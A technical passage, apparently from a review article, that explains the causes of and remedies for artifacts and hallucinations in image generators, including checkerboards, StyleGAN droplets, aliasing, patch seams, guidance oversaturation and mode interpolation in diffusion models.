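Odena and colleagues suggested that audio might be particularly prone to such artifacts, and the reason can be seen with the same layer. Suppose a network produces sound at 16,000 samples a second, and its last layer is a transposed convolution of width 3 and stride 2 with all weights equal to 1. If the layer's input is a pure note at 440 hertz, alternate output samples are about twice as large as their neighbours, which adds a whistle at 7,560 hertz (8,000 minus 440), about a third as strong as the note. Copying each input sample and then applying a filter with the same three weights instead cuts the whistle to about 3 per cent of the note. This calculation does not involve the training recordings, and even flawless recordings would not remove the whistle unless training found better weights.

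In images, frequency describes variation across space rather than time. Smooth shading is low-frequency, and fine texture is high-frequency. A transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after each value and then filtering. A flat row 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the sum of a constant ½ and an alternating row ½, −½, ½, −½. The filter has to remove the alternating part, which has the highest frequency the grid can hold and was not in the input.

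Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, argue that common enlarging methods of this kind prevent generators from reproducing the frequency content of natural images, regardless of the rest of the architecture. The discrepancy was regular enough that they could identify generated images with up to 100 per cent accuracy on the public benchmarks of the time, even where a viewer might notice nothing. Their remedy leaves the layers unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that penalizes an incorrect frequency spectrum. The second half of the test therefore has to treat the training objective as part of the construction.

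### Droplets

StyleGAN, an NVIDIA GAN known for its realistic faces, produced blobs resembling water droplets in most of its images. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found the blobs in the network's feature maps, the intermediate grids from which it builds a picture. The blobs first appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and grew stronger at each enlargement, even when they were not obvious in the finished image. This was puzzling because real photographs never contain such blobs, so a discriminator should easily learn to reject images that do.

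Karras and colleagues attribute the artifacts to a normalization step in StyleGAN that rescaled each feature map separately to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the values in one map were around 10 and those in another around 1, both maps ended up with values of about the same size, so the later layers had no information about which feature had been stronger.

Karras and colleagues hypothesize that a spike lets training bypass this normalization. Suppose a 64 by 64 map contains equal numbers of 1s and −1s, and one value changes to 640. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, so normalization shrinks the other values to about ±0.1. Training can therefore set the strength of the other features by adjusting the height of the spike, even though normalization was supposed to hold that strength constant. The spike stays in the map and appears in the picture as a droplet.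 Two observations support the hypothesis. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet failed to form, and those images were severely corrupted, with facial features that were too strong. Removing the normalization also eliminated the droplets.

Plain removal would have cost some control over the images, because StyleGAN lets a user apply the style of one picture to the coarse features and that of another to the fine ones. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced the step with a weaker one, called demodulation. A style multiplies input map $i$ by a factor $s_i$, which has the same effect as multiplying the weights $w_{ijk}$ that lead from it to output map $j$. The new step divides those weights by the spread that they should produce:

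$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk}\qquad\qquad w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $k$ runs over positions in the filter, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula assumes inputs with a standard deviation of 1 instead of using the actual values in the map, so a spike can no longer change the scale of the values around it. The redesigned network, trained on the same 70,000 photographs of faces, produced no droplets.

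Removing the blob that had appeared in most of the pictures barely changed the usual quality measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images as a separate image classifier represents them, and lower is better. On the faces, it went from 4.40 to 4.39. Precision, estimated from similar features, even fell slightly, from 0.721 to 0.702, while recall rose from 0.399 to 0.425.

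Later work supports the diagnosis but complicates it. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) describes droplets in a different network, which uses the same kind of normalization to convert images from one style to another, and remedies them by limiting the normalization's parameters. But *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports no droplets in plain style transfer with this normalization. It attributes the droplets in StyleGAN to feature values that grow from layer to layer, which the network's structure encourages. The normalization probably causes droplets only in combination with other parts of the network.

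### Texture that sticks to the screen

When a head generated by StyleGAN2 turned in an animation, the hairs and fine skin texture tended to stay at the same pixels while the face moved beneath them. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras et al., 2021) attributes this to aliasing. A grid with $s$ samples per unit of length can represent frequencies only up to $s/2$, so a finer pattern appears as a false, coarser one.

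Aliasing enters the generator in two ways. The first is imperfect enlarging. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the kind that cured the checkerboard artifact, turns each value into a two-by-two block when it enlarges a 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8, so later layers can distinguish even pixels from odd ones. The same happens at each scale, and the combined patterns encode the absolute position of every pixel. The second is the simple function that the network applies to each value separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This cuts sharp corners into a smooth wave, and those corners contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent. Karras and colleagues found that training amplifies even faint aliasing into textures fixed to the screen.

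"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" keeps the discriminator unchanged but redesigns the generator to treat its grids as samples of continuous images. Much stronger filters suppress the false frequencies introduced when the grids are enlarged, by more than 100 decibels, or to less than a hundred-thousandth of their amplitude. To apply its pointwise function, the network temporarily doubles the resolution, applies the function, filters out the frequencies the original grid cannot hold, and returns the result to the original resolution. The feature maps also extend slightly beyond the picture, so that its borders no longer provide information about position.

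To measure sticking, Karras and colleagues shifted the generator's input and checked whether the picture shifted with it. On the same set of faces, the typical mismatch fell from about 15 per cent of the brightness range (a score of 16.2 decibels) in an early version of the redesign to 0.07 per cent (63.0 decibels) in the final version built for shifts. The new network is somewhat slower to run than StyleGAN2, but its FID was 4.62 compared with 5.14, where lower is better.

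A single frame with stuck hair can look entirely normal and may lie well within the support of the data, but the source would never produce the sequence of frames. Someone who compared generated pictures with photographs one at a time would miss this flaw.

### Decoders in latent diffusion models

Many current image generators, such as the Stable Diffusion family, are latent diffusion models. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into a much smaller grid, called the latent, and to restore them. The diffusion model then removes noise from latents rather than from pixels, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent into an image. The decoder can therefore damage the image even when the diffusion model has made no error.

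Researchers can test the autoencoder directly by passing real photographs through it without the diffusion model. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the autoencoder alone reproduces 97.3 per cent of the change in frequencies that the full editing process causes in the unedited parts of a picture. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports that encoding and decoding real images removes roughly 37 per cent (about 0.2 dex) of their high-frequency power. It also measured how strongly fine detail responds to small changes in the diffusion model's output. The response was 3.5 to 11 times weaker through the decoder of PixArt, a text-to-image model, than in a model that works directly on pixels. Further training of the diffusion model can therefore do little to restore the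 missing detail if developers keep the decoder fixed.

Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *VIVAT*, describe five flaws they found while training such an autoencoder. The network's layout caused two of them. Blur around the edges came from zero padding, in which a filter that reaches past the border treats the missing pixels as zeros. Mirroring the picture at its border removed the blur, although Novitskiy and colleagues admit that many other networks use zero padding without this problem. Bright droplets came from very large values at certain places in the decoder, and an additional normalization layer removed them. StyleGAN's similar-looking droplets also involved a spike in a feature map, but normalization caused them, so they needed the opposite repair.

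The other three came from the training procedure. A grid pattern appeared when the penalty from a discriminator had too much weight, and blur appeared when too much weight went to a term that keeps the latents close to a simple bell curve. Cutting that term's weight to a tenth of its value removed the blur. A yellow tint appeared early in training and went away with longer training. The evidence for these fixes is a visual comparison of pictures from before and after several changes made together, so it isolates each cause less cleanly than the StyleGAN experiments do.

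Artifacts can also come from how people use a finished decoder. *HiWave* (2025), a method for making large pictures with existing models, enlarges an image of about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to, for example, 4,096 by 4,096. Enlarging the latent and then decoding it caused severe distortions, while enlarging the decoded image did not, even though the weights and training data were the same. The order of the steps mattered because a standard decoder does not turn an enlarged latent into an enlarged version of the same picture.

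### Seams between patches

Many newer diffusion models use transformers, which cut the image or latent into square patches and process each patch as a unit. JiT, a transformer that works on pixels without an autoencoder, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (Lukovnikov, Müller and Fischer, 2026) reports faint seams at the patch borders in JiT's images. JiT's last layer produces the pixels of each patch without access to neighbouring patches, so any continuity across a border has to come from the earlier layers, which handle whole patches.

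Lukovnikov and colleagues replaced that layer with a small stack of convolutions that covers the whole image and crosses the borders. To separate the effect of the new layers from that of extra training, they also gave the original network the same 100 additional passes through the training images. For the larger of two models, FID, where lower is better, fell from 3.51 to 2.72 with additional training alone and to 2.27 with the convolutions. A variant of FID that is more sensitive to surface detail fell from 9.15 to 6.87 and 5.35, respectively.

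These numbers do not measure seams directly, and FID can improve for the wrong reasons. In another experiment with the same model, Lukovnikov and colleagues added faint random noise to finished images, and FID improved from 4.45 to 2.72. The control is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim about fine detail than for the claim that the seams are gone.

A grid can also grow over time. In *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 17 days of output from a physical weather model. The network predicts the atmosphere ten minutes ahead and repeatedly uses its prediction as the next input. Its forecasts developed checkerboards at the scale of its patches, most visibly in smooth quantities such as temperature near the ground. Hu and colleagues argue that the cause is present before training, because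 the network's update step amplifies some patch-sized patterns. A hypothetical amplification of 5 per cent per step would multiply a pattern by about 33 over the 72 steps of a twelve-hour forecast. A new decoder that enlarges its input smoothly and then applies convolutions across patch borders greatly reduced the checkerboards, though slight traces remained in some places.

*Walrus* (2025), which presents a transformer for simulating fluids and similar systems, proves that cutting into patches and reassembling is enough to create a grid. Suppose a filter $g$ shrinks a signal $u$ of $N$ points to $M$ points, one for each patch of width $P$, and a filter $h$ enlarges it again. If $U(k)$, $G(k)$ and $H(k)$ are the strengths of the signal and the two filters at frequency $k$, the strength of the result is

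$$V(k)=H(k)\sum_{j=0}^{P-1}G(k+jM)\,U(k+jM)$$

The term with $j=0$ is the original content at frequency $k$, altered only by the filters. The other $P-1$ terms are content from other frequencies that ends up at $k$ by aliasing. As a remedy, *Walrus* shifts the data by a random amount at every step before cutting it into patches, and shifts the result back afterwards. The patch borders then fall in a different place each time, so the errors no longer accumulate along the same lines.

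### Colours that guidance pushes too far

Diffusion models that follow a written prompt usually rely on classifier-free guidance. At each step the model estimates the clean image twice, once with the prompt ($\hat x_c$) and once without it ($\hat x_u$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat x=\hat x_u+w\,(\hat x_c-\hat x_u)$$

With $w=1$ the result is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but also produce glaring colours and unrealistic detail. Suppose a pixel ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model estimates 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At $w=15$ the formula gives 2.0, twice the value of white, although both estimates were moderate.

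Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split the exaggerated difference into two components, one parallel to the estimate for the prompt and one at right angles to it. Reducing the parallel component greatly reduced the oversaturation, as they illustrate with Stable Diffusion XL at $w=15$. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead attribute the oversaturation to redundant low-frequency information that builds up over the steps. Giving this information less weight reduced the problem in Stable Diffusion XL, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.5 and in SiT-XL, another diffusion model. Both explanations may be partly right. Because each remedy changes only the sampling procedure, the fault does not lie in the training images.

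Some sampling changes have no such effect. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) shows visible distortions that persist when the number of denoising steps increases from 50 to 1,000 and the starting noise stays the same. Coarse steps therefore do not cause those distortions, though another part of the sampling procedure could.

### When the training images are damaged

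Grids and blurred edges also occur in training images, so the network's construction may not be their only cause. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression leaves visible borders between them. For a model trained on such pictures, reproducing the borders would be correct, because they are part of its data. The remedy would then be to improve the images rather than the network.

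The spacing of a grid does not always decide the matter. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks pictures by a factor of 8 in each direction, so a flaw in its decoder could repeat at the same interval as JPEG blocks. Training four models would separate the two causes:

| Training images | Network | Grid learned from the images | Grid caused by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Original | Appears | Appears |
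| Compressed | Redesigned | Appears | Disappears |
| Uncompressed | Original | Disappears | Appears |
| Uncompressed | Redesigned | Disappears | Disappears |

If compressed training images and the network's design can each produce the grid, it should appear in every model except the one with uncompressed images and a redesigned network. Training four large models takes a lot of compute, but other checks take less. Developers can generate from an untrained network, as Odena and colleagues did, or pass an uncompressed photograph through the decoder alone. They can also crop every compressed training image at a random offset. Block borders then occur equally often at all positions, so a grid learned from them should move from one generated picture to the next, while a grid caused by the network stays at the same pixels.

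Preprocessing can also damage training images. *EpiGRAF* (2022), on GANs that generate three-dimensional scenes, gives a toy example with two training images, both white apart from coloured corners. The network trains on patches of two sizes. The small patches are too small to show how the corners of an image go together, and careless shrinking of the large ones removes the corners altogether. A generator could therefore learn the wrong combinations of corner colours. Novitskiy and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. When they cut small crops directly from high-resolution photographs, the crops were magnified regions with too little fine detail, and the autoencoder trained worse. Shrinking the photographs before cropping gave better results. Inspecting the original files would not have revealed these problems, so the experiment has to vary the images as the network receives them.

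## Outputs that fall between separate kinds of training data

When training data form separate clusters, a generative model tends to produce some outputs that lie between two of them. Such an output can be sharp and free of rendering artifacts but still show something that the source of the data would almost never produce.

Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, which they define as a model generating a blend $\theta x+(1-\theta)y$ that lies outside the support of the data when $x$ and $y$ both lie inside it. With their three bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, an equal blend of 0.96 and 1.04 is 1.00, an ordinary output, but an equal blend of 1 and 2 is 1.5, which is outside the support.

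Many blends of training examples are desirable. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hands. A skin tone between those of two volunteers is fine, but a hand between two finger positions may have the wrong number of fingers. A model that never blended training examples would avoid these malformed hands, but it would also be unable to generate new skin tones.

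### Why a GAN has to cross the gap

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) argues that a GAN with a single generator cannot exactly reproduce a set of bird and cat pictures if every continuous change from a bird to a cat passes through pictures of neither. The GAN's random inputs form a connected set, meaning that one can move from any input to any other without leaving the set. The generator is a continuous function, so its output changes gradually as the input moves. The outputs therefore form a connected set too, and if they include both birds and cats, they also include pictures of neither.

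In the simplest example, the real data consist only of the numbers −2 and 2, and the random input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose the generator returns −2 for low inputs and 2 for high ones, with a straight line of slope $k$ joining the two levels. The line covers an input range of width $4/k$, so a fraction $2/k$ of the outputs falls between −2 and 2. This fraction is 10 per cent for a slope of 20 and 1 per cent for a slope of 200. A steeper line reduces the fraction, but no finite slope brings it to zero, and the methods that keep GAN training stable discourage very steep functions.

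Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, turned this into a limit on the generator's precision. They assume inputs from a standard bell curve in any number of dimensions, two equally common clusters a distance $D$ apart, and a generator whose output moves by at most $k$ for each unit of movement in the input. A band at least $D/k$ wide must separate the inputs that lead to one cluster from those that lead to the other. The border between them is smallest when it is a flat cut through the middle, so the limit holds whatever the generator does elsewhere. If $D/k$ is 0.1, a generator that produces both clusters equally often has a precision of at most about 96 per cent. If $D/k$ is 1, the limit is about 64 per cent.

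Adding clusters creates more borders between them. Tanielian and colleagues prove that, under some symmetry assumptions, precision tends to zero as the number of clusters grows if the steepness and the share of clusters covered stay fixed. In a two-dimensional test with 25 widely spaced clusters, they measured precision close to zero.

A generator can reduce this kind of error by leaving out some clusters, but that lowers its recall. Khayatkhoei and colleagues instead trained several generators together and rewarded them for outputs that could be traced to the generator that made them. Each generator could then cover its own cluster, and no input had to lead to the gap. With too few generators, some still have to bridge two clusters, and with too many, several have to share one cluster and may leave parts of it uncovered. The final version of their method therefore learns how often to use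 each generator, so that it stops using the ones it doesn't need.

### The cost of discarding what falls between

Tanielian and colleagues left the generator unchanged and discarded some of its outputs. Outputs in the gap come from inputs where the generator is steep, so a program can find suspects by nudging the input slightly, about ten times, and measuring how far the output moves. With nine bell curves in two dimensions, discarding the steepest 30 per cent of outputs brought precision close to 100 per cent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the outputs with the steepest inputs included shapes that could be either a 0 or a 6. The gains there were smaller:

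| Share of outputs kept | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.2 | 93.7 | 24.3 |
| 90% | 92.5 | 92.9 | 26.9 |
| 80% | 93.3 | 91.8 | 33.1 |

Throwing away a fifth of the output raised precision by 2.1 points and lowered recall by 1.9. FID also got worse, but Tanielian and colleagues give this little weight because FID approximates each distribution with a single bell curve, which fits separate clusters poorly. Even ignoring FID, this is a poor trade for anyone who values variety as much as validity.

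### The score between two modes

A diffusion model also starts from a connected set of random numbers and passes them through a continuous network, so its outputs cannot form completely separate groups either. The number of outputs that fall in the gap between groups depends on the score, which moves a noisy sample towards denser regions, and cannot be worked out from continuity alone.

Suppose the data are two equally common bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their true score is

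$$s(x)=\frac{0.5\,\tanh(200x)-x}{0.0025}$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that switches from −1 to 1 around zero. Just left of the midpoint the score is strongly negative and pushes a sample towards −0.5. Just right of it, the score is strongly positive and pushes towards 0.5. The slope at the midpoint is

$$s'(0)=\frac{0.25/0.0025-1}{0.0025}=39{,}600$$

and the switch takes place over a width of about 0.005, a two-hundredth of the distance between the modes. Near the centre of either mode the slope is only −400.

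The switch is this abrupt only at the end of the denoising process. The slope at the midpoint falls to about 131 if added noise widens each curve to a standard deviation of 0.2, and to zero at 0.5 because the two curves have merged into a single hump. A network therefore has to represent an almost flat function at high noise and a near-vertical jump at low noise. If the slope it learns at low noise is too gentle, it pushes samples near the midpoint too weakly, and they may still be in the gap when the process ends.

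*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyzes a case with two one-pixel training images, whose values are −1 and 1. The exact score jumps at zero and leads only to copies of these images. Chen replaced the jump with a straight line, and small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a close approximation of this smoothed score. If the line runs from $-(1-\delta)$ to $1-\delta$ at some noise level, a sample $x$ in that range ends at $x/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta=0.5$, a noisy pixel of 0.2 ends at 0.4, whereas the exact score would take it to 1.

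Training does little to correct this. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 at that moment, only 2.3 per cent of noisy training examples lie on the straight line, and the resulting squared error is about 2 per cent of that of a network that always returns zero. Yet about 2.3 per cent of generated samples would also pass through this region and end between the two training images.

Chen treats the new values as a simple form of creativity. The same two training images could come from a source that can produce any brightness from −1 to 1, which would make 0.4 a valid new output, or from one that only produces −1 and 1, which would make 0.4 a hallucination.

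### Interpolation in trained diffusion models

Researchers had already noticed mixtures of modes in GANs and diffusion models, but Aithal and colleagues were the first to study them systematically as a cause of hallucination in diffusion models. They drew 50,000 training points from their three bell curves, trained a small network with 1,000 noise levels, and generated 100 million samples. No training points lay in the gaps between the curves, but some generated samples did, and these became rarer further from the modes.

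More training data, more denoising steps and greater distance between modes each reduced the number of samples that fell between modes. The training data tests ranged from 25,000 to 500,000 points. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between the second and third modes than between the first and second. Greater distance has the opposite effect in the GAN theorem, because a generator of fixed steepness needs a wider band of inputs to cross a wider gap.

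The benefit of extra steps may not carry over to images. When Bhosale and colleagues varied the number of steps from 50 to 250 for an ordinary diffusion model trained on chessboards, the share of invalid boards varied between 62 and 70 per cent with no clear trend. More training data did help in their tests. On pictures of simple shapes, the ordinary model's error rate fell from 90 per cent with a quarter of the training set to 30 per cent with all of it.

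In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues arranged 25 bell curves in a square grid and trained a model on 100,000 points. The stray samples formed lines between nearest neighbours, along the rows and columns. Neighbours in such a grid differ in only one coordinate, which might have explained the pattern, so the group rotated the grid into a diamond, where neighbours differ in both. The stray samples still joined nearest neighbours, and none appeared along the horizontal axis, where the peaks are further apart.

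To find the cause, the group compared the learned score with the true one, which has a known formula for bell curves. At low noise, the true score jumped sharply between modes, while the learned score changed gradually. When they ran the same sampling procedure with the true score instead of the network, no samples appeared in the gaps, so the sampling procedure alone did not cause the interpolation.

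### From numbers to shapes and hands

The evidence is less direct for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 of their three-column pictures, in which no shape repeats, and about 5 per cent of its outputs contained a repeated shape. These outputs do not fit the group's definition of mode interpolation, because averaging a picture with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom gives two grey squares, but the model drew two solid ones.

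Aithal and colleagues propose that the blending happens inside the network. They took the numbers from its narrowest layer for many images and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Images with one high square and those with one low square formed separate regions, and the generated images with two squares lay between them. This supports their proposal, but only weakly, because t-SNE distorts distances, and images that lie between two groups on the plot may not lie between them in the network.

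The group draws an analogy between a sixth finger and a second square, but did not show that a six-fingered hand lies between two groups of ordinary hands in the network. Their experiment does show that the error can occur without occluded or tiny hands in the training data, since the training photographs were clear close-ups. Other explanations for the extra fingers are possible, including the way a network draws each part of a picture locally.

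### Detecting a sample that wavers

A sample in the gap should be recognizable before it is finished, because small movements there change the estimate of its final value much more than they do at the centre of a mode. In the example with modes at −0.5 and 0.5, suppose the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If a sample near the midpoint moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the ideal estimate of its final value changes from about −0.20 to 0.20. A movement of the same size at the centre of a mode changes the estimate by only 0.01.

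Aithal and colleagues built a filter on this instability. At each step $t$ in a chosen part of the process, the program records the estimated clean output $\hat x_0^{(t)}$, and at the end it computes the variance of these estimates:

$$\text{Hal}(x)=\frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\overline{\hat x_0}\right)^2$$

The filter discards outputs with a high value as probable hallucinations. The group reports that in synthetic tests it removed over 95 per cent of hallucinations and kept 96 per cent of valid samples. The useful steps were the last 15 of 1,000 for the one-dimensional numbers, but steps 850 to 700 (counting down to zero) for the shapes, because the picture had usually settled by then.

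The group labelled 88 generated hands as normal and 40 as having missing or extra fingers. The filter removed 80 per cent of the hallucinated hands and kept 81 per cent of the normal ones. At those rates it would discard about 49 of the 128 images, and roughly 10 per cent of the rest would still have the wrong number of fingers, compared with 31 per cent before filtering.

A later comparison by Triaridis and colleagues was much less favourable. They tuned the filter and let it discard 10 per cent of the outputs, and it removed 9 per cent of the hallucinations on hands and 18 per cent on the shapes. Discarding images at random without replacing them would remove about 10 per cent. The two results are partly compatible, because the original test discarded far more images and used 500 denoising steps for hands, compared with 25 in the later test. Fewer steps provide fewer estimates from which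 to compute a variance. But the comparison suggests that the filter is unreliable at a discard rate most users would accept.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Hallucinations can enter later training sets because developers collect data from a web that contains generated images. Aithal and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which each new model trains only on samples from the previous one. In the two-dimensional grid, stray samples from one generation became training examples for the next and gradually filled the gaps. By the twentieth generation, the 25 modes had almost merged into one. In the shapes experiment, the share of pictures with a repeated shape rose increasingly fast from about 5 per cent. After the first generation, the training data did contain examples of these errors, although none came from the original source.

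Filtering each generation's output by trajectory variance slowed the deterioration more than discarding the same number of samples at random. Bhosale and colleagues used a stricter filter and got an improvement. They trained a model on 90,000 synthetic pictures of playing cards, generated 15,000 more, removed every invalid one with a rule-checking program, and added the rest to the training set. They then trained a new model from scratch and repeated the process. The error rate fell from 7.98 per cent in the first iteration to 1.07 per cent in the sixth. The original pictures stayed in the training set throughout, and the program could tell whether any picture was valid, which no program can do for ordinary photographs.

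### Does a smooth score cause the hallucinations?

Replacing the learned score with the true one removed the interpolation, but the two scores differ in more than smoothness. Bhosale and colleagues tested smoothness more directly with three bell curves. They added a penalty on large weights, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. As the penalty grew, the learned score became smoother and more samples fell between the modes. Reducing the training set had the same two effects.

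They also derived a lower limit on the density $p_\theta(x)$ that a model assigns to a point $x$ outside the support. In logarithms, it is

$$\ln p_\theta(x)\ge \ln c-\left(Sd+\tfrac12 Ld^2\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the support, $c$ is the model's lowest density on the support, $S$ is the largest size of the score near the support, and $L$ is the greatest rate at which the score changes. The proof follows a straight line from the nearest point of the support to $x$. The score is the slope of the log density, so the log density can fall at a rate of at most $S$ at the start of the line, and that rate can grow by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Adding up the greatest possible fall along the line gives the formula.

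Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a low $L$ forces probability into the region outside the support. The bound shows that a model with a limited score cannot give that region zero density, but it does not prove that smoothness causes observed hallucinations. A higher $L$ lowers the minimum density, but the actual density can remain far above that minimum. In the example with modes at −0.5 and 0.5, if the support ends six standard deviations from each centre, the midpoint is 0.2 from the edge of the support. The true density at the midpoint is about $2.5\times10^{-14}$ of the density at the edge, while the minimum guaranteed by the bound is only about $10^{-361}$ of the density at the edge.

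A model with a steep score can also produce many hallucinations. Suppose a model adds a third mode at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and places a third of its probability there. A third of its outputs are then hallucinations. But the slope of the score at 0 is about −1,000,000, so $L$ is much higher than for the true distribution. $L$ doesn't measure where the score is steep or in which direction, and both affect how many outputs are hallucinations.

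For images of hands, Bhosale and colleagues report that score error accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in hallucinations in a linear fit ($R^2 = 0.44$). But score error includes mistakes other than smoothness, and the true score of a photograph is unknown, so they estimated it from noise they had added. The experiments with bell curves, where researchers know the true score and can vary the smoothness, remain the best evidence for the causal claim. The claim is well supported for simple distributions and plausible for images.

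### Training for a sharper score

Bhosale and colleagues' remedy, variance-guided score modulation or VSM, adds a term to the training objective that is large where the score changes slowly:

$$\frac{1}{\|J\|^2+\eta}$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the table of how each component of the score responds to each component of the input, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The term has more weight at low noise, where the true score jumps most sharply. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the Jacobian has about 2.4 billion entries, so the group uses a substitute. Their network also predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ for each pixel at each denoising step, and they use $-1/\sigma^2$ to approximate the steepness at that pixel. On images, the term therefore rewards small predicted variances.

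The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs for small research models, some working on pixels and some on latents:

| Training images | Pixel model | Pixel model with VSM | Latent model | Latent model with VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.33 | 5.15 | 19.66 | 16.54 |
| Shapes | 29.50 | 3.00 | 7.17 | 4.67 |
| Playing cards | 22.41 | 2.33 | 17.60 | 7.60 |
| Chessboards | 71.00 | 56.01 | 11.66 | 9.28 |

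Bhosale and colleagues report a reduction of up to about 25 per cent, which fits the largest differences if they mean percentage points. Their rate for shapes is higher than Aithal and colleagues' 5 per cent partly because they also count misplaced and missing shapes. The improvement is consistent across datasets, though much smaller for most of the latent models. Its size is uncertain because the rates come from samples of 600 images, and the ordinary pixel model's rate on hands was 23 per cent in one experiment and 11 per cent in another. Strengthening the penalty beyond a certain point increased hallucinations again, because the penalty began to outweigh the normal training objective.

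Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, sharpen the score of a finished model during sampling. In one dimension, they replace the score $s$ with

$$s-\alpha s''$$

where $s''$ is its second derivative and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Between two modes the score dips and then rises to a peak. The second derivative is positive at the dip and negative at the peak, so subtracting it deepens one and raises the other, and a sample in the gap receives a stronger push outwards. For images, the program estimates a similar quantity, the Laplacian, by adding and subtracting small random changes and running the network again. With their settings, each sharpened step needs seven runs of the network instead of one.

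Sharpening reduced the number of samples between modes, out of 100,000, from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. Among 1,000 pictures of shapes, the share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0 to 2.1 per cent, but the share of blank, mostly noisy pictures rose from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent. The share of good pictures stayed at 92 per cent, so sharpening moved samples out of the gap without producing more valid pictures. Chandran and colleagues call the method destructive for this reason, and add that its settings are hard to tune. It could still be useful where a blank picture does less harm than a plausible wrong one.

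### Does a sharper score bring back copying?

A perfectly sharp score would be no remedy if it were the exact score of the training set, because the model would then only reproduce its training examples. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore recommends more smoothing to reduce memorization, whereas other researchers sharpen the score to prevent hallucination. The paper explains that a smoothed score lets several neighbouring examples determine the output together, though an isolated or duplicated example may still be memorized.

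The two aims are compatible if the gaps between modes are much wider than the gaps between examples in the same mode. In Aithal and colleagues' one-dimensional test, each mode has about 17,000 training points, and the gap between two modes is about 0.7 wide. A network can learn the jump across such a gap and still be far too smooth to separate neighbouring training points. With only a few examples in each mode, the two kinds of gap are closer in size, so it is harder for a network to learn the jumps between modes without also separating neighbouring points.

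Chessboards are an extreme case because each valid position has exactly one picture in the standard drawing style, so each is in effect a mode of its own. A model could easily avoid invalid boards by copying training boards, but the penalty did not reduce novelty here. The ordinary model produced 60,842 valid new boards, compared with 69,950 when Bhosale and colleagues had the model learn variances as well, and 77,421 with VSM. More than half of the gain came from learning the variances. The test is lenient in that it counts a copy of a training board with one pawn moved as new.

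Triaridis and colleagues try to sharpen the score only in the directions that cause errors. At each step of their method, Dynamic Guidance, a classifier identifies the most probable mode for the noisy image, and the program pushes the image towards that mode. The target can change as the image develops, whereas ordinary classifier guidance chooses a target at the start, which may be far from where the initial noise would lead. For images that should contain only one type of shape, the modes are triangles, squares and pentagons. Measurements showed that the method sharpened the score along a direction that changed one shape into another and left it unchanged along a direction that only moved a shape.

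Dynamic Guidance reduced hallucinations by 74 per cent on these pictures and by 45 per cent on hands. The classes for hands were only left or right and palm or back, so the method also corrected some errors that do not lie between its classes. In a test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older text-to-image model, a language model listed specific versions of a vague prompt, such as a horse galloping or lying down for "a horse in a field", and a second model then selected the version closest to the unfinished picture. The share of pictures that 18 participants judged hallucinated fell only from 52.7 to 45.3 per cent.

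Dynamic Guidance can still reduce variety. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised precision from 0.53 to 0.77 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.52, and Triaridis and colleagues found that some classes appeared too often. In a different measurement, the model's recall was 0.26 before guidance and 0.23 with it, so most of the shortfall was already there, although Bhosale and colleagues attribute the low recall to a collapse onto a few modes.

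## Extra fingers and limbs from drawing each part locally

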